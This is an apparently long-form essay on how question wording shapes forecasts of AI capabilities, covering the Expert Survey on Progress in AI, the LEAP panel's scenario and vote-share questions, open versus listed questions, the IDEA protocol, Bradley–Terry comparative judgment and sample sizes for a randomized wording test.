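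This method fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme answers with milder ones, but the result was close to the ordinary average only when the cutoffs were about 10% and 90%. Those cutoffs treat 5% and 0.1% as the same answer, which is a serious defect in a summary of low probabilities. Adamczewski used the median instead, mainly for convenience and with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

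A summary of forecasts about feats can hide the same kind of disagreement. If a researcher averages twenty forecasters' probabilities for each feat on a list and picks the most impressive feat with an average of 5%, that feat may be one that nineteen forecasters dismiss and one expects.

### Every task and every occupation

The survey's other large inconsistency appears whether the question fixes the year or the probability. Respondents expected machines to master every task long before they could take over every occupation. The combined forecasts reach 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, and the difference has been more than sixty years in every round from 2016 to 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 put the chance of full automation of labor at 10% within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200.

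This is odd, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines can do everything a surgeon does better and more cheaply than the surgeon, it is hard to see what is left to automate. The definitions are also nearly identical. Both concern what unaided machines could feasibly do, not whether they are adopted, and both exclude work where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury.

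Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A person who fears a war or an economic collapse could give later dates for occupations than for tasks without contradicting themselves.

The assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap. If it explained the whole gap, respondents would expect full automation of occupations to come later only because something might disrupt science first. The average chances within 10 years were 18% for tasks and 6% for occupations, so respondents would need to see roughly a two-in-three chance of a major disruption in that time. The averages at 20 years, 35% and 12%, also require about a two-in-three chance, which would leave almost no additional risk in the second decade. It is hard to believe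 that AI researchers expect this.

The other difference is that respondents answered earlier questions before reaching the one about occupations. They estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it. After that, they could hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. Respondents who went straight to "every task" may have pictured typical tasks and overlooked the hardest ones.

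This explanation seems stronger, because the word "every" makes the answer depend entirely on the hardest case, and only one version made people look for that case. But the series always came before the occupations question, so the survey can't separate the effect of the series from the effect of the word "occupation". An experiment could easily separate them by leaving out the series for half the respondents, or by asking people given the other version to name the last task that machines will master.

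Respondents may also have taken "occupation" and "task" to cover different kinds of work. Grace and colleagues write in their preprint that, from their experience of testing the questions, some people might include physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks. "Task" may also suggest something short and self-contained, whereas an occupation includes months of deciding which tasks to do. To the extent that people had different events in mind, the gap isn't a framing effect, because their beliefs about the two events could differ.

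Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One reason for pooling them is that people who cite the survey tend to cite only one version. Of seven articles that cited either forecast, six reported only the one for tasks, which is much earlier.

Sweeping answers to threshold questions can be misleading. One respondent might name "doing every human job" and another "doing every task people do". A reader would take these for the same forecast, yet the median respondent in the survey put a 10% chance of one 5 years away and a 10% chance of the other 40 years away. Asking respondents to name the hardest thing their feat includes would show whether they had thought about it, and might change their answer. Asking them first for an easy task and a barely believable one might also change their answer,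 so answers given with and without this step aren't comparable.

### An older experiment that points the other way

Psychologists compared the two kinds of question long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 article by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment with 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values to match a stated probability. For each quantity, they gave either a low value that the true figure had a 10% chance of falling below or a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding.

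A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds that the true figure lay on one side or the other. Their median odds were 3 to 1, but would have been about 9 to 1 if the two kinds of question were equivalent. The second group therefore gave about a 25% chance to an outcome that the first group had put at 10%.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this by anchoring. People who name a value stay too close to their best guess, and people who give odds stay too close to 50–50. The true figures showed that both groups were wrong, in opposite directions. Outcomes that the people naming values had put at 10% occurred 24% of the time. The people giving odds assigned an average probability of 34% to outcomes that occurred 26% of the time.

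If both ends of a range are wrong this often, an 80% interval contains the true figure only about half the time. O'Hagan noted the same overconfidence in people's 95% intervals.

The AI survey doesn't fit this pattern at the low end. The fixed-probability half put a 10% chance at 5 years, while the fixed-year half didn't reach 10% until 10 years, so the fixed-year half's probabilities were further from 50%. If the pattern had held, the 10% dates would have been too close to people's best guesses, and the fixed-year half would have given those dates a chance of about 25%.

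At the high end, the survey's results resemble those of the older experiment. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 90% chance on machines mastering every task within 50 years, while those given fixed years put only a 50% chance on it within 40 years. A tendency to give answers closer to 50% could explain some of this difference, but it can't explain the lower probabilities at the other end of the same curve.

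The subject matter may explain the difference. There is a distance from New Delhi to Peking, so nobody can reject the question. An AI researcher can doubt that machines will ever master every task, and can say so by answering the fixed-year question with a probability of zero. Respondents to the survey also gave three answers together, so they may have spread them out to look reasonable. The medians for tasks (10%, 30% and 50%) are evenly spaced although the years are not, and the medians for occupations (40, 70 and 100 years) are evenly spaced too. But medians of many people's answers can be evenly spaced by coincidence.

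### Which evidence applies to feats

Both experiments compare naming a value with giving a probability, and a threshold question asks people to name a feat at a stated probability. If one group named a feat at 10% and a second group estimated that feat's probability, the second group's answer would be above 10% by analogy with the distance experiment, but below 10% by analogy with the AI survey. Even the direction of the effect is therefore uncertain.

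The survey's advantage is that it is about AI and many of its respondents are experts, but it always supplies the event and asks for a date or a probability. The distance experiment is closer to naming feats in that naming a feat at 5% means moving away from what one expects, much like choosing an unusually high value for a distance. Some feat must also lie at the limit of what a system can do, just as a distance must have some value, so respondents can't reject the whole question as they can when asked about full automation.

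The two results need not conflict about whether people name feats that are too modest. In the survey, the fixed-probability answers are bolder than the fixed-year answers, but both could still be too cautious. Feats named at 5% might come true more than 5% of the time, as the outcomes in the distance experiment did, even if another group judges them less than 5% likely. Only later events could show whether they do.

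In the 2023 survey, the median respondent in the fixed-probability half gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2028. Someone with that belief, asked for the most impressive thing AI had a 10% chance of being able to do by 2028, should have answered "everything". It seems unlikely that half of the researchers would have written this. They would probably have thought of something like proving a difficult theorem, without noticing that doing every task also met the stated probability.

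If so, asking for a feat instead of a date could change the answers even more than asking for a date instead of a probability. No one has run this comparison, and the survey can't substitute for it.

### Why nobody knows which framing is more accurate

In 2017, AI Impacts wrote that it did not know which framing gave more reliable answers, and Grace and colleagues repeated this about the 2023 results. The framings are hard to compare because the main events lie in the future. If machines master every task in 2035, the fixed-probability half will look better, and if it takes until 2070, the fixed-year half will. Either result would be only weak evidence about calibration, because it would be a single event.

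The survey's 39 more specific tasks offer a better test because they allow a comparison across many forecasts, and respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years. However, the tasks aren't independent. If AI progresses faster than researchers expected, whichever framing produced earlier dates will do better on nearly all of them. If fixed probabilities did better for this reason, that would show that they suited this period in AI, not that they capture people's beliefs more faithfully.

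Questions with known answers avoid this problem, and on them, fixing the value and asking for the probability works slightly better. In the distance experiment, the group that gave odds was off by 8 percentage points and the group that named values by 14. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, from 2008, also found a small advantage for fixed values, which is evidence against using threshold questions. But the advantage may not carry over to technology forecasts, where people can doubt that an event will ever happen.

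Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to look for if people have no definite belief until someone asks. Adamczewski notes that one could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. On this view, the two framings lead people to form different answers, and neither distorts a belief they already held. Someone who has never thought about what has a 5% chance of happening in AI has to work out an answer on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.

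*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys, but such surveys are still useful. The longer of the two 2023 estimates for every task, 34 years under fixed years, was still shorter than the 37 years in the previous year's combined forecast. Grace and colleagues also found a significant shift toward earlier dates among people who had received fixed probabilities. The conclusion that researchers had moved their forecasts earlier therefore doesn't depend on the framing, although the specific year 2047 does.

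Threshold questions could work the same way. If a questioner asks similar groups the same question, at the same 5%, a year apart, and the second group names much more impressive feats, expectations have probably changed, even if both groups' answers are too bold or too modest. If one group names feats at 5% and survey respondents give the same feats 3%, the gap is much weaker evidence of a difference in belief, because the difference in format alone might produce it.

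## Asking an open question or offering a list

Bayesed's question asked respondents to name the feat themselves. Listing ten feats and asking for the probability of each would have made the answers easy to compare, but the list would have suggested how much progress it was normal to expect.

Answers to an open question show what people think of without help, which isn't always what they consider most likely. Someone who doesn't mention robots may doubt that robots will improve, or may not have thought about them. With a list, everyone gives an estimate for robots, including people who had no opinion until they saw the question.

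### The last job to be automated

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI mostly supplies the events, but its question about which occupation machines will take over last is open. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into the job families of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. These were the five largest groups:

| Job family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
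| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Opinion was more scattered than the ranking suggests. If all 774 respondents to the question about full automation also named an occupation, the leading family of occupations got only about 12% of the answers, and the top five together got 40%.

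The coding makes hundreds of different answers countable, but it hides which jobs people named and why. O*NET puts chief executives in the same family as farmers, and poets in the same family as professional athletes. Someone who names a poet probably has a different limit of AI in mind from someone who names a gymnast, but both answers are counted under the same family.

The ranking also depends on how O*NET defines its groups. If it had separated computing from mathematics, the same answers would have split into groups of 50 and 41, and the sciences would have come first with 77.

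The answers weren't entirely unprompted either, because they came right after questions about four specific occupations. Two of those were AI research, which is in the leading family, and surgery, which is in the third. The earlier questions may have put these fields in people's minds, or AI researchers may think their own work is unusually hard to automate, and the counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

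### A game with the tasks supplied

In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, Carlini (2023) supplies the tasks and asks players for the probability that GPT-4 will solve each one. Players see each question, such as what the capital of France is, along with its correct answer. Carlini made the game because many people speak confidently about what language models can and can't do, and Carlini's impression is that they often don't know what current models are capable of.

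Since every player judges the same tasks, the game can show that one person is better calibrated than another. An open thread can't easily do this, because one respondent may have chosen a feat that is much easier to forecast.

Players given a list of tasks may try to guess why each one is there. They may assume that a question about the capital of France is an easy warm-up, or that a strange puzzle was included because GPT-4 did something surprising with it. A player who reasons this way is partly forecasting Carlini's taste in questions, and may forecast less accurately on tasks that come up in ordinary use.

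Whoever supplies a list of feats also sets their conditions. Ajeya Cotra chose the feats for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, and so could set the conditions that mattered to the forecast. The feat about playing Pokémon, for example, allowed "a similarly difficult video game" and ruled out special fine-tuning. Someone who judges a feat from a list has to accept its conditions or guess the missing ones.

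### Three scenarios for 2030

The most ambitious recent use of supplied answers is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

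One question in the first survey described three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. The table summarizes the descriptions, which filled more than two pages.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make quick, incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
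| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by people | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Self-driving cars | Better, but can't go everywhere a human driver can | Can go anywhere a human driver can | Also 99.9% safer than human drivers, and able to leave the road |
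| Household robots | Make coffee and handle a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do this in any US home as fast as most people, without help | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing too |

A capability counted, even if nobody used it, as long as AI could do the task about as reliably as a professional, at a computing cost no higher than that professional's pay for the same amount of time.

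Respondents then estimated what percent of LEAP panelists, at the end of 2030, "will choose" each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress." On average, experts answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves about 49% for moderate. The public averaged 26% for rapid progress, and superforecasters averaged 14%.

Each scenario bundles many feats that may not arrive together. One respondent expected rapid progress in most areas but only moderate progress in robotics. The instructions for such cases were to choose the best overall match, so two people who expected the same mixture could choose different scenarios because one cared more about robots.

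### How slow is slow progress?

In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress. Bouchard thought it described AI that was at or near AGI. The question offered nothing lower, so respondents who expected AI to stagnate had to choose the slow scenario. Worse, a list that starts this high might make people think substantial progress is the least they should expect.

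Bouchard later put the chance of the slow scenario's capabilities arriving by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%. To show that others also found the scenario demanding, Bouchard cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. But the Metaculus question has many requirements that the slow scenario lacks, so its later date may partly reflect a harder task. Figure's dishwasher demonstration also makes a chance below 0.1% look too low, at least for that part of the scenario.

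One of the report's co-authors replied that "best matching" covered any outcome below the slow scenario, and that a longer list would have strained respondents more. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy and colleagues seem to have read that scenario similarly, since their summary describes it as a plateau "at close-to-current levels".

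Another defense was that a large effect should have shown up elsewhere. Other LEAP questions let people predict very little progress or impact, and those answers did not obviously conflict with the scenario answers. Respondents also did not give the slow scenario the overwhelming share we might expect if most of them thought it was a high bar.

This is some evidence against a huge effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The other questions cover things like electricity use and drug sales, and nobody knows which answers would match 28% for slow progress. As Bouchard pointed out, measuring the effect requires at least two versions of the question. One commenter suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025, and asking separately what AI could already do. That would have kept disagreements about the present from affecting forecasts for 2030.

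Bouchard also cited the institute's older survey on existential risk, in which one version of the question produced far lower estimates. That version asked for "1 in X" instead of a percentage, but it also gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, so the survey doesn't show which change mattered more. Still, anyone who adds comparison events to a threshold question should avoid very rare ones, because they may lead respondents to name feats far less likely than the stated probability.

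### Removing an option

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments testing what happens when a list leaves something out. The lists gave possible reasons why a car won't start. One group saw six kinds of cause, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, plus "all other problems", which they gave an average probability of about 8%.

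Another group saw a list without the starter, the ignition and vandalism. These causes belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47% but rose only to 14%. The missing 33 percentage points went to the causes still on the list. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

The LEAP question had no "other" option, so the comparison is only an analogy. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that AI will barely improve by 2030. Slow progress is the best match, so the expert should assign all 20 points to it. The car experiment suggests that the expert might assign some of those points to moderate and rapid progress instead, because nothing on the list reminds them of stagnation. Adding a fourth option, "little or no progress", might therefore lower the numbers for all three existing scenarios.

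People may also lean toward giving each option an equal share, which would be 33% with three scenarios. This could explain why the public gave rapid progress a higher probability than the experts did, if the public had less information and stayed closer to 33%. However, the answers to another question in the same survey don't fit this explanation. It asked for the chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at each of six levels, from that of a leading brand of windshield wipers to that of the rise of humans. An equal split would put 33% on the top two levels combined. Experts put 32% there, and the public put 22%.

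The public looked more optimistic than the experts on one question and less optimistic on the other. The questions differ in date, subject and number of options, and any of these differences might explain the reversal. Anyone who saw only one question would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which group generally expects more from AI.

A list of feats should include some that seem too easy and some that seem absurd, and respondents should estimate the chance of each feat separately. If they must divide 100% among the feats, adding one feat takes probability away from the others, even though an AI system could achieve all of them.

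### A share of panelists is not a probability

The LEAP report first said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would *choose* rapid progress. Bouchard illustrated the difference with an election, in which a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through an example. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the forecaster expects 49 of 57 panelists to recognize it. If it doesn't, 13 will choose "rapid" anyway. The average number of panelists choosing it is

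0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21,

which is 37% of the panel. (titotal rounds this down to 20 panelists, or 35%.) A forecaster who simply named the most likely number would say 13, or 23%. The same person could reasonably give either answer, depending on whether they thought of the average or the likeliest outcome. The institute's planned scoring rule for questions that ask for a single number favors the average, but few respondents would work that out in the middle of a survey.

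Going from the answer back to the belief is even harder. Let p be the chance of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it otherwise. The expected share is

S = pa + (1 − p)b.

The table shows what an answer of 23% implies about p under different views of the panel.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Implied chance of rapid progress |
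|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 86% | 23% | Almost zero |

The 23% can be read as the chance of rapid progress only in special cases, such as when the panel is certain to be unanimous and correct. The last row uses titotal's panel. Someone who expected 23% of panelists to be wrong in this way could give the average expert's answer while thinking rapid progress was nearly impossible.

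The institute asked about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives a way to score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also gave the example of Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say separates his own view from his forecast of theirs. titotal accepted that scoring was useful but replied that one number can't separate the two. An answer of 50% might come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who expects the panelists to choose at random.

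After the criticism, the institute changed the report. By December 2, 2025, it had reworded the sentence about a 23% chance to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the problem didn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

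The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show how respondents understood it. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had misread the question. Murphy and colleagues also quote explanations that suggest some respondents were thinking about AI and not about votes. One wrote that the rapid scenario "essentially describes AGI" and gave 2030 as their median date for it. The average therefore probably mixes forecasts of the panel's votes with probabilities of the scenario itself.

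titotal's solution was to ask more than one question. Respondents would first give the chance of each scenario, which shows what they believe. They would then give the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, which the institute can score.

### Wording in the 2026 surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute handled a similar problem better in the panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026. It asked for the *probability* that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. The outcome still depends on the panel's judgment, but the wording makes clear that the answer is a probability and not a share of votes.

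Experts gave a median year of 2050, assuming that a majority would agree at some point before 2100. With an 80% chance of that happening, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance before 2065, or 60% overall, so interpolating linearly between the two dates gives an overall 50% date of about 2057. Comparing 2050 with an unconditional 50% date from another survey would therefore make the panel look about seven years more optimistic than it was. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

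The institute's post also describes AGI in two ways. The main definition requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. A footnote mentions beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is harder, so quoting the 2050 date with the footnote's definition makes the forecast sound bolder than it is.

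The same survey repeated the question about AI's impact by 2040, which has experts directly give a probability for each level. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The share who thought level 8, a "technology of the century" like electricity, was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Since the people and the levels were the same, differences in the list can't explain the change. The levels are vague, though, and the institute said in 2025 that it would not try to decide which level came true.

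### From open answers to a list

LEAP also combined the two formats. In its first survey, people described in their own words the main cognitive limitations of AI in 2025 and those they expected experts to identify by 2030. The institute grouped the answers into seven limitations, including made-up information, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In the second survey, respondents predicted what percentage of panelists would still consider each one serious at the end of 2030.

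This uses respondents' ideas and still produces comparable numbers, but the question wasn't completely open because it gave three examples of limitations. Two of them, hallucination and limited metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), ended up on the list, which may be because they are important, because the question mentioned them, or both. A $200 prize for good answers may have helped offset the influence of the examples, since the institute said that people were likely to win by naming an important limitation that few others mentioned.

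Grouping the answers also made one of the seven items ambiguous. It combined noticing one's own errors, knowing when to ask for help and continuing to learn after training. If AI systems in 2030 notice their errors but can't learn anything new, a panelist may not know whether to agree that the limitation remains.

A researcher could do the same with feats. One group would answer an open threshold question at 5%, without examples. The researcher would compile their answers into a list, keeping each feat's conditions and combining two feats only if the same test would settle both. A second group would then give a probability for every feat on the list. If the first group named "tutor undergraduates" at 5% and the second group gave it 20%, the researcher could ask both groups what they had imagined. The people who named it might have pictured a semester of teaching, and the others a single good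 explanation.

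## Collecting the answers and testing whether wording moved them

Bayesed's question got about two dozen comments on LessWrong, but only seven people proposed a feat. One feat, scaring Eliezer Yudkowsky, was probably partly a joke, and another was the remark about solving alignment. Only three of the seven indicated what chance they gave GPT-4. The public format also affected the answers, because people chose whether to reply and could read everyone else's replies first.

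### What a public thread does to answers

Nostalgebraist, who wrote *gpt-4 prediction*, considered answering the failure question with Morse code but decided not to. If other readers also left out answers they had come to doubt, the posted answers overstate how confident LessWrong's readers were.

People who answer late may also know more than those who answer early. In *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, one respondent put 70% on GPT-4 being unable to explain how chess would change if pawns could advance up to six squares on their first move. Another reader tried this on GPT-3 and got a trivial answer, then got a much better one after adding an explanation of why such answers didn't count. Anyone who replied after that had evidence the first respondent didn't have.

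Readers also said which kinds of answers they liked. One called a prediction about writing a five-page story the best in the thread and complained that the ones about math, games and language puzzles were "judging a bird for being bad at swimming". Someone who read this comment might have looked for a writing task even if they had first thought of a board game.

Votes also influence the answers. A link on *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022) shows that LessWrong introduced agree/disagree voting on all new comment threads on June 24, 2022, two months before bayesed's question. Such a vote is hard to interpret for a feat named at 5%, because a reader who disagrees with "grandmaster on Codeforces" may think the chance is 0.1%, or 50%, or that the feat isn't impressive.

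One reader voted against the forecast implied by the remark about alignment, but another wouldn't have been surprised if a human researcher could solve alignment using an existing GPT as a source of ideas. These are different feats, and the vote total doesn't show which one people were voting on.

Early votes can also affect later ones. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al.) describes an experiment on a site that, according to MIT News, worked much like Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly changed the ratings of 101,281 comments. Raising a comment's rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and increased final ratings by 25% on average, while users tended to correct ratings that the researchers had lowered. The LessWrong post *Meta* raised this as a concern about LessWrong's own scores. The experiment measured votes, so it doesn't show that votes change which feats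 people name. But if a forecaster reports only the top-rated feats, early votes may have partly determined which feats those are.

Editing an answer can also erase information. The respondent who chose translation overwrote the original feat, so we can't see how modest it was. The Codeforces respondent left the original answer in place and added an update below it, so readers can see both.

### Answering privately first

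Researchers who collect expert judgments often use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each person first gives a private estimate. They then see the group's anonymous estimates and comments, discuss them, and privately give a second estimate. The organizers average the second estimates, and nobody has to agree with the group.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict quantities such as the density of starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. Of the 58 who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate. Some of the improvement came from correcting mistakes. One participant predicted 60 starfish per two-minute survey, then changed this to 0.6 during the discussion; the true figure was 0.14. Two questions were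 also ambiguous, although the agencies that collected the data had checked them for clarity. The facilitator clarified them before the second round.

In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), Wintle, Smith and colleagues had 25 people estimate the chance that each of 25 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. After discussion, 254 estimates improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. The average Brier score, which measures squared error and is zero for a perfect forecast, fell by 0.03, a modest gain given that participants' first-round scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251.

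Everyone in both studies could discuss their estimates, so some of the improvement may have come just from taking a second look. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people who see others' estimates move toward the more common values, which can make a group appear to agree on a figure far from the truth. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that earlier studies conflict on whether such influence helps or hurts. Hemming and colleagues think discussion helps when its purpose is to clear up ambiguity and consider other evidence, not to reach a consensus.

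*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol to estimate the parameters of AI risk models. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* is closer to a threshold question, because its 33 participants were asked to submit their own issues before any were scored.

For a threshold question, respondents could privately write down a feat, its conditions and their reasons, then read the other answers and decide whether to name a different feat. The researcher should keep both answers. The second may be better thought out, but only the first is suitable for testing the wording, because answers are no longer independent once respondents have read each other's.

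### Putting different feats on one scale

To find out whether one wording produces more ambitious answers than another, a judge has to compare feats as different as tutoring and competitive programming. The first step is to remove everything that shows which question the respondent saw, because a judge who saw "1%" next to a feat might assume it was more impressive. "GPT-4 could plausibly become a grandmaster on Codeforces" and "5%: grandmaster on Codeforces" both become "Reach a grandmaster rating on Codeforces". "It won't be able to multiply 5-digit integers" becomes "Multiply two five-digit numbers". Conditions that belong to the feat, such as a ban on fine-tuning, should stay.

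People who did not answer the question then see two feats at a time and choose the more impressive one by bayesed's definition. This method, called comparative judgment, builds on the idea that people are better at comparing things than at rating them one by one (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024, *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*). Schools use it to grade writing, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) mentions that it is used to rank language models by their outputs.

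The Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into a scale. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each feat i a positive strength aᵢ, and the probability that a judge chooses feat i over feat j is

P(i over j) = aᵢ / (aᵢ + aⱼ).

Suppose 30 judges compare each pair of three feats, with these invented results:

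| Pair | Judges' choices |
|---|---|
| Tutoring or translation | 20 to 10 for tutoring |
| Codeforces or tutoring | 20 to 10 for Codeforces |
| Codeforces or translation | 24 to 6 for Codeforces |

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can set translation to 1. Judges prefer tutoring to translation by 2 to 1, so tutoring has a strength of 2. They also prefer Codeforces to tutoring by 2 to 1, so Codeforces has a strength of 4. The model implies that judges will choose Codeforces over translation 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the time, which matches the 24 out of 30 in this example. Real results would not fit so neatly, so a computer would find the strengths that fit best.

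Researchers usually work with the logarithms of the strengths, here 0, 0.69 and 1.39. Each step of 0.69 means that judges prefer the higher feat by 2 to 1, not that it is twice as useful.

Fitting the model can also obscure disagreement about what "impressive" means. Suppose the first two results stay the same, but judges prefer translation to Codeforces by 20 to 10. Each feat then wins 30 of its 60 comparisons, so the model gives all three the same strength. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although no pair split evenly. Perhaps the judges thought about usefulness when comparing some pairs and about expert skill when comparing others. Researchers should check the model's predictions against the actual choices before using the scale.

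A feat that wins every comparison, as "solve alignment" might, also causes difficulty because no finite strength fits it. Software usually applies a small correction, and one common setting counts 20 wins out of 20 as 19.7. Pairing feats of similar strength gets more information from each choice, but Hamilton and Tawn found that doing this with the most common correction can seriously bias the estimates, so random pairs are safer.

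One comparative-judgment platform asks schools for 20 comparisons per item. Each comparison covers two items, so 100 items would require 1,000 in total. The judging should also happen before the model's release, because judges may no longer find tutoring impressive once students use GPT-4 as a tutor.

### Asking a second group for the probabilities

The scale shows how ambitious the answers are, but not whether respondents really thought their feats had a 5% chance. To check this, a second group can estimate the probability of each feat the first group named at 5%, much as players do in Carlini's game. The second group shouldn't know about the 5%, and the list should include much easier and much harder feats so that nobody can guess the figure.

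If the second group's median is close to 5%, people seem to mean roughly the same thing by "5%" whether they are naming a feat or judging one. The forecasts could still be wrong, because both groups could share a mistaken view of GPT-4.

If the second group's median is 20%, the first group may have named feats that were too modest. If it is 1%, the first group may have paid little attention to the stated probability and named the most extreme feat they could think of. A median slightly below 5% wouldn't be surprising, though, because people who search through many feats tend to pick one whose chance they have overestimated.

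The two groups may also have different opinions about GPT-4. To check, the researcher can ask some of the first group to come back a few weeks later and estimate probabilities for a list that includes the feat they named. Someone who named a feat at 5% and now gives it 25% has contradicted themselves, unless they have learned something new about GPT-4 since.

The same check can estimate what probability respondents took "plausibly" to mean. If the second group gives a median of 15% to feats that other people said GPT-4 "could plausibly do", then 15% is a rough estimate.

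### A randomized test of the wording

A proper test would use a model that isn't out yet and randomly give each person one of four questions:

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Word | What is the most impressive task that the model could plausibly do? | What is the least impressive task that the model could not plausibly do? |
| Number | What is the most impressive task that the model has at least a 5% chance of being able to do? | What is the least impressive task that the model has at most a 5% chance of being able to do? |

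The instructions should otherwise be identical, and everyone should answer privately. The failure question in words should not use "could plausibly fail to do". That phrase would let people name a task that the model will probably manage, so the question would not be the opposite of the success question.

The main comparison is between answers to the verbal and numerical wordings within each column. In the success column, the extremity effect would make answers to "could plausibly" more impressive than answers to "5%". If the "could plausibly" answers are less impressive, people probably took "plausibly" to mean a higher chance than 5%.

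A gap between the success and failure answers is harder to interpret, because it may just mean that people expect the model's abilities to be uneven. But if the gap is much wider with the word than with the number, the wording probably causes part of it.

Two more groups could test whether people respond to the stated probability at all. One would name the most impressive feat with at least a 1% chance, and the other would do the same for 10%. The groups should be separate because anyone who saw both questions would realize that the 1% feat ought to be harder. The judges would compare two feats at a time, choosing which is harder for an AI and which is more impressive. If the 1% feats are harder but no more impressive, people may have lowered the probability by adding pointless conditions. If the 1% feats are no harder, there is little reason to take the "5%" in anyone's answer literally.

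### How many people the test needs

The number of people depends on the size of the difference the researcher wants to detect, measured in standard deviations of the impressiveness ratings. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, using the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The exact group sizes in this table come from MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*. The second column assumes that the ratings follow a bell curve.

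| Difference | Chance that a random answer from the higher group is more impressive than one from the lower group | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 64 | 256 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 175 | 700 |

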